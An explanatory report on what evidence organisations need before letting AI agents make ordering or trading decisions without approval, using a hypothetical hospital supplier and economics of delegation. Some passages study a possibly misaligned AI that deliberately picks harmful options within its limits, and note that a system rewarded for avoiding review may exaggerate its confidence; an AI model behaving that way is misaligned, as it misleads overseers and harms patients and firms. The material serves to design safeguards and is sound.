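# Evidence Standards for Giving AI Systems Discretion over High-Stakes Planning

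## What it means to give an AI system discretion over plans

Every day, organisations that move goods or manage money plan how much stock to buy, where to send it, which assets to hold and when to sell them. Software has long supported this work with forecasts and fixed formulas, while people made the choices. AI agents can now make some of those choices. Anthropic's statement of principles, *Trustworthy agents*, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and use of tools, working out how to reach a goal rather than following a script. According to *The Mills Review* from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the firms the FCA regulates are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

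Planning discretion is the authority to choose among permitted courses of action without case-by-case approval. Delegation means handing that authority to a person or a system, within stated limits. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also counts the transfer of responsibility and accountability as part of delegation, but it is doubtful that these transfer to an AI system. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio argues that regulators and courts have consistently left accountability with the organisation that switched the agent on. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 38% of regulators surveyed placed primary responsibility on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of industry respondents.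 If Nandakumara is right, an organisation remains liable for the choices it delegates to an AI system, which is a good reason to ask for evidence before delegating.

### Prediction, advice, rules and discretion

A hypothetical distributor that supplies hospitals orders 50 products each week, from saline to surgical gloves, using a reorder rule. When stock of a product falls below a set level, the distributor orders enough to bring it back up to a target. If the level for saline is 400 cases and the target is 1,000, a count of 350 cases leads to an order of 650.

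A model that forecasts demand for 300 cases of saline next week makes a prediction, which doesn't commit the distributor to buying anything and can be checked against the week's sales. A program that suggests ordering 900 cases gives advice, which a buyer can accept or ignore. A fixed reorder rule may run overnight with nobody watching, but it involves no discretion, because its author decided in advance how much to order at each stock level. Discretion starts when the distributor lets an AI system depart from that rule. The system might order 900 cases because a storm threatens the factory, or none because a large customer is about to change brands, without anyone approving the order.

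The same distinctions apply to managing an investment fund. An estimate of next year's bond returns is a prediction, and a memo urging the manager to sell shares is advice. A fund with a target of 60% in shares may rebalance by rule, selling some as soon as they pass 65%. A system with discretion could delay the sale for two weeks, or sell half as much, as long as the portfolio stays within the fund's mandate.

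In *Innovation in Automated and AI-Driven Decision Making*, Zhu, of Australia's national science agency, similarly distinguishes execution (applying rules), deliberation (reasoning) and discretion (choosing where the rules leave the answer open). Calling a product an "agent" does not specify which of these it does. In 16 of the 20 case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), practitioners had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Such an agent may reason at every step but have little discretion over the plan.

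The distinction also affects what evidence an organisation can collect. The organisation can check a forecast against the outcome and inspect a rule before it runs. A discretionary order is harder to judge, since nobody wrote it down beforehand and its merit depends on what would have happened if the organisation had followed the rule instead.

### Four degrees of authority

Engineers have graded the division of work between people and machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. This scale suits open-ended work such as programming, where agent and user pass a draft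 back and forth. Orders and trades are more discrete, and four degrees are enough to describe who decides them. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, also uses four, from pure assistance to "human-out-of-the-loop".

| Degree | What the AI system does | What a person still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Recommends an order or a trade | The whole decision, including whether to read the advice at all |
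| Proposes, and a person approves | Prepares a complete decision and waits | A yes, a no or a change in each case |
| Acts within limits | Carries out its own decisions inside set bounds and refers the rest | The bounds, the exceptions, later review and withdrawal of the authority |
| Acts alone | Makes and carries out every decision | Monitoring through logs, and an off switch |

A system that only advises or proposes has no planning discretion on paper, because a person decides each case. In practice, this depends on how carefully that person reviews the proposals. A buyer at the invented distributor who has one hour to review 50 proposed orders can spend about 70 seconds on each, and may spend less after some months of sensible proposals. Zhu remarks that real control is unclear when an AI system recommends and a human approves, and Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals as an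 open design problem. Timing also matters, because an agent may ask only after it has done something irreversible, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls notification rather than control.

When a system acts within limits, a person sets those limits instead of reviewing each decision. The distributor might let the system change any order with an approved supplier by up to a third and require it to send all other changes to a buyer. A fund might cap the size of each position and the day's total trading. Anticipating bad cases is harder than spotting them in review, but the work of setting limits does not grow with the number of orders.

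At the highest level of discretion, the system acts on its own, and people can only read its logs and shut it down. Shutting it down gives them less control than it may seem, because it stops future orders but doesn't fix a shortage that earlier orders have already caused.

Users can also give an AI system more authority out of habit. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of the company's programming agent let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still supervising it, but in a different way. Programmers can usually learn this way safely because they can restore yesterday's code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety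 Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a more deliberate approach, in which developers use an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. To apply that advice, an organisation has to specify what it means by performance and what it will compare that performance with.

### Baseline, track record and evidence standard

The baseline is the simple rule or model against which other decisions are compared. For the invented distributor, it is the reorder rule. An override is a decision by a person or an AI system that departs from the baseline's recommendation. For example, ordering 900 cases of saline when the rule recommends 650 is an override of 250 cases.

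The incumbent is the person, team or process that makes the decisions now. The incumbent and the baseline are the same if the distributor's buyers place exactly the orders that the rule produces. But many buyers adjust such figures by hand. An AI system could then do better than the rule but worse than the buyers, and a comparison with the rule alone would not show this.

A track record is a log of a system's decisions and their outcomes. A year's record at the distributor would cover 2,600 product orders, each with the stock count, the rule's order, the system's order and what happened to stock and costs afterwards. An evidence standard specifies in advance what such a record, or any other evidence, has to show before the organisation grants or widens discretion. It must be set in advance because a manager who has already seen the results can always find a threshold that those results meet.

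### Averages, standard deviations and confidence bounds

Suppose that the AI system saves the distributor an average of 2,000 dollars a week compared with following the rule. That average can hide large differences between weeks. Over five weeks, for example, the system might save 9,000 dollars, lose 5,000, and then save 3,000, 1,000 and 2,000. The net saving is 10,000 dollars, an average of 2,000 a week, but the system saved exactly 2,000 in only one of those weeks.

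The standard deviation measures how widely the weeks scatter around their average. The five weeks here differ from the average by 7,000, 7,000, 1,000, 1,000 and 0 dollars. The squares of these distances add up to 100 million. Dividing by four, which is one less than the number of weeks, gives 25 million, and the square root of that is 5,000. A standard deviation of 5,000 dollars with an average of 2,000 means that losing weeks are not unusual.

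Five weeks give only an estimate of the long-run average, the figure that would emerge if the system went on working under the same conditions indefinitely. A lower confidence bound is a cautious version of that estimate. The 95% bound comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions with fresh records, would give a figure below the long-run average 95 times in 100. The usual formula starts from the observed average and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of weeks. For five weeks the multiple is about 2.13:

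2,000 − 2.13 × 5,000 / √5 ≈ −2,800 dollars

A system can therefore have a record that looks like a steady gain and still lose money in the long run. The lower bound tends to rise towards the average as more weeks are recorded, provided that the weeks are independent and none is extremely different from the rest. The second condition is the main concern for a distributor.

### Size of the loss and whether it can be undone

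The distributor fears a supply failure in which a critical product runs out at several hospitals at once, and emergency purchases, penalties and lost contracts cost it 5 million dollars. One such failure would cancel 2,500 weeks of average savings, so the decision to delegate depends on whether these failures are rare enough for delegation to save money overall.

"High-stakes" here covers two separate properties, the size of the loss and whether anyone can undo it. Tomašev and colleagues also list these as separate task features, which they call criticality and reversibility. Either can occur without the other. If the system buys $2 million too many gloves, the loss could be large, but the distributor can cancel the order before it ships, return the gloves or sell them over the following months. A fund that sells a few shares at a poor price loses little but cannot undo the sale; it can only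 buy the shares back at the current price. Tomašev and colleagues give a financial trade as an example of an irreversible act for which a delegator should impose stricter safeguards. The supply failure is both large and irreversible, since a later order cannot undo a hospital's cancellation of an operation.

The easier a mistake is to reverse, the more a later check can help. A buyer who reviews the system's orders every Friday will catch the surplus gloves in time, but may not discover the missing saline until the shelves are empty. Letting the system act within limits, with weekly review, can therefore be prudent for one product and reckless for another.

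Few of the actions agents take today are irreversible. Anthropic estimated the share at 0.8% in a sample of nearly a million tool calls, which are single operations such as reading a file or sending a message. The figure is weaker evidence about planning than it seems, because almost half of the calls came from software engineering, Anthropic's own model classified them, and counting single calls gives an inventory check the same weight as the purchase order that follows it.

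### How far firms let agents decide in 2026

For decisions of this kind, most firms still limit agents to giving advice or making proposals that a person approves. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% of the UK financial firms that responded had deployed agents, mostly to recommend actions. It also reports that 2% had given agents broad autonomy and fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades or initiate payments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses, so the 2% would be about two firms. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on the Financial Times. The pattern is similar in supply chains. RELEX Solutions, which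 sells planning software, found in its survey *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026) that 10% of supply chain leaders trusted AI with critical decisions without human review. MHL News' *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations* reports that 25% of the 1,000 executives surveyed by the consultancy Capgemini expected fully automated supply chains within three to five years, down from 37% in 2025. By contrast, Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that more than half of 3,600 business decision-makers said their AI systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. However, that question also covered chatbots and process automation, and a system that acts within defined rules may only be carrying them out, so the lower figures are a better guide to who decides on large orders and trades.

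## What has to be shown before authority is handed over

An organisation cannot know how an AI system will perform until it has authority, so an evidence standard must specify how much doubt is acceptable. That depends on how much the system helps in ordinary weeks, how much more often it leads to disaster, and how much harm a disaster would do.

### The break-even rule

Let G be the average weekly gain from delegating, leaving out weeks with a supply failure. Let L be the cost of a failure, and d the amount by which delegation raises the weekly probability of one. Delegation pays on average if

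G > d × L

For the invented distributor, G is 2,000 dollars and L is 5 million dollars, so d must be below 2,000 / 5,000,000, or 1 in 2,500. The AI system must therefore add fewer than one failure every 2,500 weeks (about 48 years) on average. This limit applies only to added failures, so if the distributor's buyers already let one happen every 5,000 weeks on average, the system breaks even at three failures every 5,000 weeks in total.

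The gain is an estimate, so a cautious distributor would use its lower confidence bound instead of the average. A bound of 1,000 dollars tightens the limit to one added failure in 5,000 weeks. If the bound is below zero, as it was after the five weeks in the earlier example, giving the system authority would be justified only if it prevented failures.

The rule also treats each failure as a separate event. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models incidents that trigger further incidents, and an organisation that switches between full delegation and human-assisted decisions as the risk changes. If each supply failure caused half a further failure on average, each original failure would account for an average of two failures, including itself (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on), so the limit on original failures would halve.

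Even with the right numbers, an average can be a poor guide to a single large loss. At exactly the break-even rate, the distributor saves about 1.04 million dollars over ten years and has a 19% chance of at least one added failure. If a loss of 5 million dollars would bankrupt it, it should insist on a lower rate, because it could not use later savings to recover. Koopman (2024), a specialist in vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, questions whether multiplying a near-zero probability by a catastrophe gives a meaningful figure. Small errors in the probability do matter. If the distributor believes the added rate is 1 in 2,500 but it is really 1 in 250, failures cost an average of 20,000 dollars a week, ten times the savings, and the distributor would need years of weekly records to tell the two rates apart.

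The same arithmetic applies to a single order. If a good order gains g and a bad one loses l, placing it pays when the probability that it is good exceeds l / (g + l). If g and l are both 2,000 dollars, this threshold is 50%. If g is 2,000 dollars and l is 5 million, it is 99.96%. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) uses this idea to set an agent's permissions. The agent may act alone only if the probability that an action meets every condition of the policy reaches a threshold, which stays the same or rises as the action becomes more severe.

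A rule of this kind has to multiply the harm an error would cause by the probability of the error. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) lets a system proceed only if expected benefit minus expected harm exceeds the cost of a qualified review, and sets a separate minimum for authority. But its formula subtracts the full harm, whatever the probability of an error. For the distributor, it would subtract the full 5 million dollars, and no system could pass.

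### Three rival standards

The break-even rule is one way of requiring a system to do better than the incumbent. An organisation could instead set an absolute limit on harm, or require that even the worst case be acceptable. Much of the debate over these standards comes from self-driving cars, where the incumbent is a human driver.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace the comparison with human drivers to a German ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that licensing automated vehicles is justified only if they promise less harm than human driving. That standard leaves open which human driver to compare against. The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes a "careful and competent" driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The distributor must likewise choose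 whether to compare the system with all its buyers' past orders, including rushed ones, or with what a careful buyer would have ordered.

An absolute limit applies however well or badly the incumbent performs. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman argues for making a system acceptable first and optimising safety or profit afterwards. He and Widen consider a reduction in total harm necessary but not sufficient. They imagine self-driving cars that halve road deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses. A limit on total deaths would not prevent this, so they also want limits on the risk to each group and on negligent driving.

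An organisation that applies a worst-case standard considers what would happen if the system were as bad as the evidence allows. The standard belongs to a branch of economics concerned with finding policies that work under every explanation consistent with the known facts. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) treats it as one end of a scale, on which a decision-maker can give the worst case any weight from 0 to 1 and the best case the rest.

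Two invented cases show where the standards differ. In one, the buyers are bad at their job and the AI system would reduce supply failures. In the other, the buyers are excellent, and the system would save $2,000 a week but cause more supply failures, which nobody could undo. The absolute limit in both cases is one failure in 2,500 weeks.

| Standard | Poor incumbent: failures fall from 1 in 250 weeks to 1 in 1,000 | Irreversible loss: failures rise from 1 in 10,000 weeks to 1 in 3,000 |
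|---|---|---|
| Better than the incumbent | Delegate: avoiding failures is worth 15,000 dollars a week | Delegate if only money counts, since added failures cost about 1,170 dollars a week; refuse if failures count |
| Below an absolute limit | Refuse | Delegate |
| Acceptable in the worst case | Refuse, unless limits on the orders rule out a failure | Refuse, unless limits on the orders rule out a failure |

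The absolute limit works badly in both cases. Under it, the distributor keeps buyers who fail four times as often as the system in the first case, and accepts a system that fails three times as often as the buyers in the second. Comparing the system with the incumbent works better, but in the second case the result depends on what the distributor counts. The 5 million dollars includes only the distributor's own costs, not the harm to the patient whose operation the hospital cancels.

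The worst-case standard is too strict as a yes-or-no test, since almost any system could fail badly, but it is more useful for choosing limits. The distributor could let the system order more saline than the reorder rule recommends, but never less. The worst result would then be a surplus, which the distributor can sell, although it could no longer save money by holding less saline. Comparing costs is enough for gloves, but for saline the distributor should also require that failures do not rise.

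### The cost of waiting

One objection to a strict standard is that it leaves the existing decision-makers in charge for longer, so their mistakes continue. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (RAND, 2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, quantifies this objection for self-driving cars by modelling 500 possible futures for American roads. In one example, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, improve with use, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every future modelled. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, and states that this did not influence the work.

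The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve by driving on public roads. It also assumes that regulators can recognise a car that is 10% safer, but Koopman and Widen reply that regulators cannot do this early on. American drivers travel about 74 million miles for each death, while robotaxi companies were claiming one to three million miles each at the time. Evidence on less severe crashes accumulates sooner. The UK consultation cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. But Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a fleet, which a forecast that treats accidents as independent would miss. Kalra herself says that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry, and that the right safety threshold probably lies between "just better than average" and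 "nearly perfect".

Each week of delay costs the distributor with poor buyers an average of 17,000 dollars, of which 15,000 comes from failures the system would have prevented and 2,000 from lost ordinary savings. Half a year of extra testing would cost 442,000 dollars, which is a serious argument against requiring more evidence than the decision needs. This argument is weaker than the one about cars because an ordering system can log the orders it would have placed without placing them, so the distributor can gather part of the evidence before it grants authority.

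The distributor can also improve the incumbent. If the buyers run out of saline too often, raising the reorder level may prevent most of the failures without an AI system. Koopman and Widen describe a related problem they call a risk subsidy. Automatic emergency braking may give a car fewer crashes than the average car even though its self-driving feature makes it more dangerous than it would be with a human driving. They cite an analysis in which early adopters of one automation feature had an estimated crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than off. If the distributor increases its saline stock on the day the AI system takes over, comparing the system's results with the old buyers' will wrongly attribute the benefits of the extra stock to the system.

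### Better information and different aims

Economists have studied delegation between people since the 1970s. In the classic model, which goes back to Bengt Holmström, a principal delegates decisions to an agent with more information but somewhat different aims. More freedom lets the agent use that information but also pursue its own aims. The principal therefore sets the range of permitted decisions and lets the agent choose freely within it.

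Suppose that the right weekly order of saline is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 cases, and that the harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size. The AI system can calculate the right quantity but always proposes 100 cases more, perhaps because its developers penalised shortages too heavily. If the distributor ignores the system and orders 500 cases every week, the average squared error is about 83,300. If the system has full discretion, every order is 100 cases too large and the average is 10,000. Capping orders at 900 cases lowers the average to about 8,700, because it reduces the error in the largest orders.

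The best amount of discretion depends on the system's bias. If the system is biased towards ordering 300 extra cases, full discretion gives a squared error of 90,000, which is worse than ignoring the system. A cap of 700 cases reduces the error to 54,000, so limited delegation is still better than none. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) offers a different compromise, a weighted average of the AI system's recommendation and that of a validated reference process. With a weight of 0.4 on a system that recommends 900 cases and 0.6 on a rule that recommends 650, the order is 750. Averaging works for quantities but not for the distributor's choice between two suppliers.

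Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished in 1997 between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over the decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI and argues that a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off. The buyer with 70 seconds per order has formal authority but perhaps little real authority. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. If its reviewers lack these, an organisation should ask for evidence even about a system that only makes proposals.

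In the saline example, the distributor knew the size of the bias. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, consider that assumption unrealistic for AI.

### When the system's aims are unknown

Fudenberg and Liang drop the assumption altogether. In their medical example, treating a patient who would benefit scores 1, treating one who would not scores −1, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. The designer, who sets the AI system's limits, knows what share of each group would benefit but not which patients. The system has further inputs, such as scans, and exact information about how they relate to the outcome. It is either aligned and maximises the designer's score, or misaligned and minimises it.

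If 400 of 900 patients would benefit from treatment, then without the system the designer does best by treating nobody, because treating everyone scores 400 − 500 = −100. If the designer instead sets a quota of 400 and lets the system choose the patients using unrestricted inputs, the score can range from 400, if the system picks all 400 who would benefit, to −400, if it picks only patients who would not.

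Each design gives such a pair of scores, and the pairs that no other design can beat on both counts form what Fudenberg and Liang call the risk-reward frontier. With unrestricted inputs, the frontier is a straight line on which each extra point in the best case lowers the worst case by one point. A designer who puts more than half the weight on the worst case should therefore not use the system at all. A quota of 200, which scores 200 in the best case and −200 in the worst, does not improve this trade-off, but it does limit the damage. Without a quota, a misaligned system could treat all 500 patients who would not benefit.

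Restricting the inputs improves the trade-off between the best and worst cases. Suppose the designer provides only inputs that leave every patient with at least a one-in-three chance of benefiting, and sets a quota of 150. An aligned system may still find 150 certain successes and score 150. A misaligned one can do no worse than 50 successes and 100 failures, a score of −50. The designer therefore gains three points in the best case for each point lost in the worst. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, this design scores 3/8 × 150 − 5/8 × 50 = 25, compared with −100 for the unrestricted quota of 400.

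In a group where treatment usually fails, the designer should allow inputs that identify clear successes and restrict those that identify clear failures, because a misaligned system would use inputs of the second kind to choose whom to harm. Where treatment usually works, the default is to treat everyone and the system's job is to find the exceptions, so the designer should instead allow inputs that identify clear failures and restrict those that identify clear successes.

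This also explains why reliance should begin with the groups whose outcomes are most uncertain. Fudenberg and Liang compare three age groups with success rates of 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10. As the designer becomes more cautious, the 1/10 group is the first to lose the AI system and the 4/9 group, whose rate is closest to one half, is the last. The guaranteed minimum chance of success cannot exceed the group's average. Even the strictest minimum for the 1/10 group therefore lets a misaligned system treat patients who have a 90% chance of failure, while the minimum for the 4/9 group can be high enough that the worst choice still has nearly a 50% chance of success.

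For the distributor, the treatment would be an override of the reorder rule. The distributor could start with products for which overrides help about half the time, cap the share of orders the system may change, and withhold data on which hospitals have the smallest reserves.

But the ordering of groups is less helpful when the loss, l, is far larger than the gain, g. The dividing line then moves from one half to l / (g + l), which was 99.96% for the supply failure. Fudenberg and Liang do not work out the ordering for groups between one half and a higher line, and most saline orders would probably fall in that range. The designer in their model can also choose exactly how informative the inputs are, whereas a distributor would struggle to prove that a year of hospital emails contains no information about who is vulnerable.

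A track record matters little in this model. The designer needs past data for each group's success rate, but makes one decision and learns nothing about the system from the results. In the model, the system also makes no honest mistakes and has no mild biases. For an ordering system, these seem more likely than complete hostility, so the worst-case scores are better for setting limits than for predicting losses. Fudenberg and Liang leave repeated decisions to future work, noting that early delegation would reveal something about the system's aims but risk early harm.

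### Trust in every decision or in one kind

Herrmann and colleagues ask how much a principal must trust an agent before delegating to it. They consider the agent's accuracy, values and reach (the decisions and options available to it). The trust required depends on whether the principal is willing to delegate every possible problem or only some.

If the principal and the agent share the same values, the principal will be willing to delegate every problem only if it has what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust in the agent. They take this result from earlier work by Kevin Dorst and others. Total trust means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least some level, the principal expects at least that level too. For example, a distributor who learned that the AI system expected demand of at least 300 cases would also expect at least 300, and the same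 would hold for every price, delay and cost.

The condition is even harder to meet if the principal and the agent may have different values. To be willing to delegate every problem, the principal must agree with how the agent ranks the available actions once she learns its beliefs and aims. A single disagreement is enough to prove this. Suppose the distributor would still prefer to order 650 cases after learning what the system believes and wants, while the system prefers 900. Then we can construct a problem where those are the only options and the choice matters only in the situation where the two disagree. Delegating that problem would make the distributor worse off, so the distributor cannot be willing to delegate every problem.

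Delegating a particular kind of problem requires much less. Herrmann and colleagues describe a bet that pays one dollar if it rains. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will say either 60% or 40%, but the principal believes it is far too timid, and that rain is certain when it says 60% and impossible when it says 40%. If the bet costs 50 cents, the agent buys it only when it will win. If it costs 90 cents, the agent never buys, and neither would the principal on her own. She never loses by delegating this bet, even though she disagrees with the agent's probabilities and, at 90 cents, would buy after hearing it say 60%.

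In practice, the principal rarely knows which problems will come up. Herrmann and colleagues therefore compare the expected results over the problems she would face with those over the problems the agent would face. They conclude that a biased agent can be worth using if it is accurate enough or has access to better options. One of their worked examples does not support this. They recommend paying an expert 50 dollars to decide whether to open a box, but the outcomes listed in the appendix average about −2 dollars, compared with 0 for leaving the box shut. The listed outcomes also omit the fee whenever the expert leaves the box shut, and including it lowers the average to about −27 dollars. The error does not affect the theorems.

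The theorems assume that both parties have consistent beliefs and preferences, and that the agent is certain of its own. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems based on neural networks may not fit this description, and argue that opaque systems would only make delegation harder. That is plausible for a system whose choices vary with the wording of a request or with the stakes, since the distributor has no stable ranking to agree with. The proof also requires that any two available actions can be combined into a third, which follows one in some circumstances and the other in the rest. Minimum quantities and supplier contracts rule out many such combinations of a distributor's orders. The distributor may therefore be able to delegate all of its ordering with less than total trust, but it cannot conclude that the system should also negotiate contracts.

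Reach is the hardest part to assess from past orders. Once suppliers know that software decides what to buy, they may offer it short-lived discounts for unusually large purchases, which they never offered the human buyers. The distributor would then be relying on the system for a kind of decision not found in its own records.

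## Scoring overrides against a baseline

A distributor may want to know whether an AI system's departures from the reorder rule improve on the rule. Psychologists have long asked a similar question about experts and formulas. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians' judgments about how people would behave with predictions from formulas that combined a few recorded facts. The formulas usually did at least as well. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which reports that 136 studies had made the comparison by then and no more than 5% favoured the clinician. The rest include ties, and the formula's lead is usually modest. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found that statistical methods were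 13% more accurate in the most stringent sample.

Meehl also described a case in which someone should override a formula. Suppose the formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should override the prediction, because the injury is certain, its effect is obvious, and the formula cannot account for it. An impression that he is tired would be a much weaker reason to depart from the formula.

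The invented distributor faces a broken-leg case when a hospital writes to say that it will close its operating theatres for a month. The reorder rule responds only to the stock count, so it would go on ordering as usual. Meehl's studies mostly compared clinicians and formulas working separately, so they don't settle how often such cases arise or whether people recognise them. Someone who overrides a formula has already seen its answer and chooses when to change it, so judging those choices requires scoring the overrides themselves.

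### Forecast value added

Forecast value added is the change in forecast error produced by one step of a forecasting process. *FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) describes how to calculate it. For each product and week, the company logs the model's forecast, the final forecast after any override, and the demand that followed. It also logs a naive forecast, usually the previous period's demand. Comparing the average errors at each step shows which steps reduced error.

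Companies usually measure forecast error by the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of the error, in either direction, as a percentage of actual demand. In Gilliland's illustration, the naive forecast has an error of 50%, the model 40% and the final forecast, after the override, 42%. The model reduces the error by 10 percentage points and the override adds 2 back, so the company would have done better to use the model's forecast unchanged. An override that pushed the error above 50% would have made the final forecast worse than the naive one, which takes almost no effort to produce.

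IBF (2014), a trade body for business forecasters, gives an example of a forecast made in four steps. The errors after the four steps are 40%, 38%, 39% and 42%, so the last two steps, a consensus meeting and an executive's changes, make the forecast worse. A company that stores only its final forecast would see the 42% error but could not tell that these steps had increased it.

The next table shows four invented weeks of demand for saline, in cases. Demand in the week before was 400.

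| Week | Naive forecast | Model's forecast | After override | Actual demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 450 | 475 | 500 |
| 2 | 500 | 440 | 500 | 400 |
| 3 | 400 | 450 | 550 | 500 |
| 4 | 500 | 450 | 300 | 250 |

The average error is about 41% for the naive forecast, 27.5% for the model and 15% after the override, so the overrides reduce the model's error by 12.5 percentage points. The whole gain comes from week 4, when the hospital closed its theatres and the planner knew about it. Over the first three weeks, the planner's average error was 13%, compared with 10% for the model. The record therefore supports overriding for theatre closures and little else, but a distributor looking only at the total would conclude that it should let the planner override freely. Four weeks are far too few to support either conclusion, and Gilliland warns that small differences may be due to chance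 even in much larger records.

Relative absolute error expresses the same comparison as a ratio. One common version adds up the overrides' absolute errors, in cases, and divides by the baseline's total. The overrides missed by 225 cases in all and the baseline model by 340, which gives 225 / 340, or 0.66. A ratio below 1 means the overrides were more accurate than the baseline. For the first three weeks the ratio is 175 / 140, or 1.25, so the overrides were less accurate over that period. *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* groups this measure with forecast value added and others that judge a forecast against a benchmark. It also points out that some error is unavoidable because demand always contains some randomness, which a comparison with a benchmark allows for and a percentage alone does not.

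### Scores for probabilities

An AI system may also forecast the probability of an event, such as a late delivery. The usual measure of accuracy for these forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome over all the forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible.

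Suppose that a fifth of the distributor's past deliveries arrived late, and that two of the next ten do. A baseline that says 20% every time scores

(2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16

The AI system says 60% for three of the deliveries, of which two arrive late, and 10% for the other seven, which all arrive on time. Its score is

(2 × 0.4² + 1 × 0.6² + 7 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.075

The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the system's error to the baseline's, here 1 − 0.075 / 0.16, or about 0.53. This means the system has removed about 53% of the baseline's error. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a negative score means that the distributor would do better to predict 20% every time.

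The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes that the probability is p but states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. Someone who believes that a delay is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%. If the rule used the absolute difference instead of its square, the expected score would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so they could expect a better score by exaggerating.

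Honest probabilities matter when an organisation lets a system act alone only above some threshold, such as the 99.96% calculated earlier for a single order. But the guarantee covers only the score, so if developers also reward the system for getting orders through without review, training may still favour exaggerated probabilities.

A proper score can cover quantities as well as yes-or-no events. In *Reply to the Commentaries*, Tichy (2024) argues for the ranked probability score, which applies the Brier calculation to every possible level of demand and adds up the results. At 300 cases, for example, it compares the stated probability that demand will be 300 or less with what happened. This suits stock planning because the distributor needs to know how high demand might go as well as the most likely figure.

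### What planners' overrides have achieved

Much of the evidence on overrides comes from four companies based in Britain: a national retailer, a food company, a pharmaceutical company and a maker of cleaning products. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) uses more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes collected from them. In each company, software produced a forecast and planners could change it, often in a meeting with colleagues from sales and marketing. On average, the overrides improved accuracy in three of the four companies.

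The improvement was small for the effort involved. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports an improvement of 3.6 percentage points, excluding the retailer. The food company's planners changed 91% of their forecasts, and the pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

The average also hides a large difference between raising a forecast and lowering it. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper on the same companies, reports the two separately. The three manufacturers forecast monthly and the retailer weekly, always one period ahead. The first three columns of figures below give the average percentage error after removing extreme values, and the last gives the median before and after the override.

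| Overrides | Naive forecast | Software's forecast | After override | Median error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward (4,013) | 39.8% | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% to 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward (3,392) | 41.4% | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% to 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward (3,049) | 27.6% | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% to 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward (2,409) | 24.5% | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% to 20.9% |

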